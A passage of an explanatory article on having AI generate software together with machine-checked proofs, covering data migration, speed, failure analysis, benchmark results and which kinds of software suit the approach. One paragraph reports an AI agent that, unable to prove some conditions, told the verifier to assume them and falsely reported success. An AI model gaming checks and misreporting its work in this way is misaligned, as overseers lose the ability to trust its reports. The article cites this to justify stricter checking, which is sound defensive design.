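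This may be unavoidable for widely used software such as CPython, whose behaviour is in practice the only exact definition of Python. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar constraint on operating systems. Linux has changed how it shares processor time between programs more than once, but it had to preserve the behaviour that existing programs could observe, and an operating system may keep old and new mechanisms side by side for years.

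### Old data in a new format

New code may also store data differently than the old code. Suppose the first version of the booking service saves the start and end of each booking in minutes after midnight, so a meeting from 9:00 to 10:00 is (540, 600). The next version saves the start and length, so the same meeting should be (540, 60). If the new program read the old data without converting it, it would treat the meeting as lasting 600 minutes and ending at 19:00.

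Chlipala's solution is to make the old data part of the new specification. The new version has to start from any database that the old version could have left behind, either by keeping its format or by converting it. In symbols:

    for every old database d:
      bookings_new(convert(d)) = bookings_old(d)

Here `bookings_old` and `bookings_new` turn stored numbers into the bookings they represent. A program that copied the 600 unchanged would fail this requirement. People therefore have to keep the description of each data format under version control, even if the generator chose it.

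The same requirement can expose a conflict between old data and new rules. The old database may contain two bookings for the same room, one from 9:00 to 10:00 and the other from 10:00 to 11:00. If the new specification requires 15 minutes between bookings, no conversion can meet that rule and keep both bookings unchanged. The proof will fail before the new version goes into use, and people can decide whether to move old bookings or exempt them.

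### Fast enough programs

A specification of sorting allows bubble sort, a very slow method. For a million items, bubble sort can need about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. At a billion comparisons per second, bubble sort can take over eight minutes, while the good method takes about a fiftieth of a second.

SpecFS avoids such choices by letting developers describe an algorithm or give a hint, such as to read a large stretch of a file at once. Chlipala would rather state the speed requirement and let the generator find a way to meet it, and he notes that several projects have proved limits on the speed of real code. Both approaches make the specification longer. When there is a proof, though, reviewers can mostly ignore the hints, because a bad hint can make the program slow or cause the generator to fail but can't make a wrong program pass the checker.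 SpecFS has no proofs, so it lacks this protection.

A speed requirement also needs to describe how people will use the program. One change to SpecFS collected writes in memory before saving them. This eliminated up to 99.9% of write operations in one test, but increased the number of reads in a test with large files.

Verified code can still be fast. SampCert, which adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, has more than 12,000 lines of Lean proofs. According to a presentation by Lean, Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service, and it generates one common kind of noise more than twice as fast as an unverified library.

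### Finding the cause of a failure

If two groups turn up for the same room and nobody knows the booking service's code, someone still has to find out what went wrong. The proof rules out a mistake in the code it covers, so investigators can start with the specification, the trusted base and the proof's assumptions. For example, the bug reported on kirancodes.me in verified compression software was in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted base.

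Chlipala suggests that generators attach notes to the code linking each part to the requirement behind it, and that specifications could require such notes. He considers the details an unsolved research problem. The SpecFS developers began looking for bugs in the generated C code, as they would with code written by people, but usually found that the mistake was in the specification. So with tests alone, people may still have to read some code when something fails.

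Some programs are proved correct because their faults would be hard to find. A research note from zkSecurity describes programs that run on virtual machines that produce cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. When something goes wrong, outsiders see only meaningless numbers and may never find the cause. The project therefore has Claude Code write the programs directly in RISC-V assembly and prove them correct in Lean. The programs have no version in a language that is easier to read.

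### When the generator finds nothing

A generator may fail because no program can meet the specification, as with the back-to-back bookings. It may also fail to find a correct program when one exists, or write one and fail to prove it correct. The checker can't distinguish these cases, because in each one it receives no valid proof.

AI tools fail to prove code correct less often than they did. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* describes a 2025 benchmark on which general-purpose models produced verified programs for 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (October 2026) reported proofs of all 1,325 theorems for a benchmark of 1,007 contest problems. The second task was easier in one respect, because the prover received the finished code as well as the specification. Writing both the code and the proof for a larger project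 is still harder, as the Vero benchmark showed.

An agent that gets stuck may also falsely report success. *Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes an agent working in SPARK, a version of the Ada language for verified software. When it couldn't prove some conditions, it told the verifier to assume them and then reported success. The checker in step 3 of the workflow therefore has to use the approved copy of the specification and reject any new assumptions.

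A failed attempt doesn't have to interrupt the service, since the company can keep running the last accepted version. SpecFS similarly stays in operation while its generator prepares a new version. But keeping the old version doesn't help if the company needs the change urgently, for example because an attacker is exploiting a gap in the old specification.

### Losing track of how the software works

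People who never read the code will eventually stop understanding how it works. Stannard doesn't mind this, because he never wanted to learn the full syntax of the two command languages that ShellSyntaxTree analyses, and he wouldn't have written the program without AI.

The usual reply is that people should understand the specification instead of the code. Monperrus suggests keeping it under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading. This quickly becomes less realistic as specifications get longer. Monperrus mentions Attractor, a project that published only its specification, which is about 34,900 words long. Reading it once at the same speed would take almost six hours.

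Monperrus also suggests giving a specification to two engineers or two AI models and comparing the resulting programs. If the programs behave differently, the specification is probably ambiguous. But agreement is weak evidence that the specification is unambiguous, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

Understanding the specification is enough to decide what the software should do next, but not always enough to solve the problem when the generator fails. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, for example, had to help design the layers of their proof. A company whose engineers had forgotten how such systems work might be unable to step in when its generator got stuck. It could reduce this risk by keeping the generated code and having a few people study it. The SpecFS code, at least, is easy to read.

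### Software that qualifies today

A program is a good candidate for this workflow if people can state its purpose exactly, its specification is much shorter than its code, it interacts with few outside systems, and current AI can find the proofs. The table gives a rough assessment of different kinds of software.

| Software | Ready today? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic data structures | mostly | A stored set should behave like a mathematical set |
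| Cryptographic functions | mostly | They have exact mathematical definitions, but timing leaks need separate requirements |
| Compression | mostly | A few statements cover its purpose, given a formal version of the file format |
| Compilers | partly | Language definitions are long, though many programs can share them |
| File systems and operating systems | partly | Proofs need models of disks, processors and crashes |
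| Tools for loosely defined languages | rarely | There is no exact definition to prove anything about |
| Business and consumer applications | rarely | They have many rules, screens and connections to other systems |

Cryptography has some of the clearest examples. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a small C library for a kind of digital signature meant to withstand quantum computers. AI models wrote most of its proofs under human guidance. Reviewers can concentrate on checking whether the definitions describe the intended signatures and attacks, and whether the security guarantee is strong enough to be useful.

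Existing code can qualify too, if it has a clear standard to meet. For its October report, Anthropic also used Claude to prove that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the zlib data format.

Applications in the bottom row often contain parts that belong in a higher row. In a booking application, for example, the rule against double bookings is short and exact enough for a generator and a proof checker to handle. People test the booking screen and read the code that sends the invitations.
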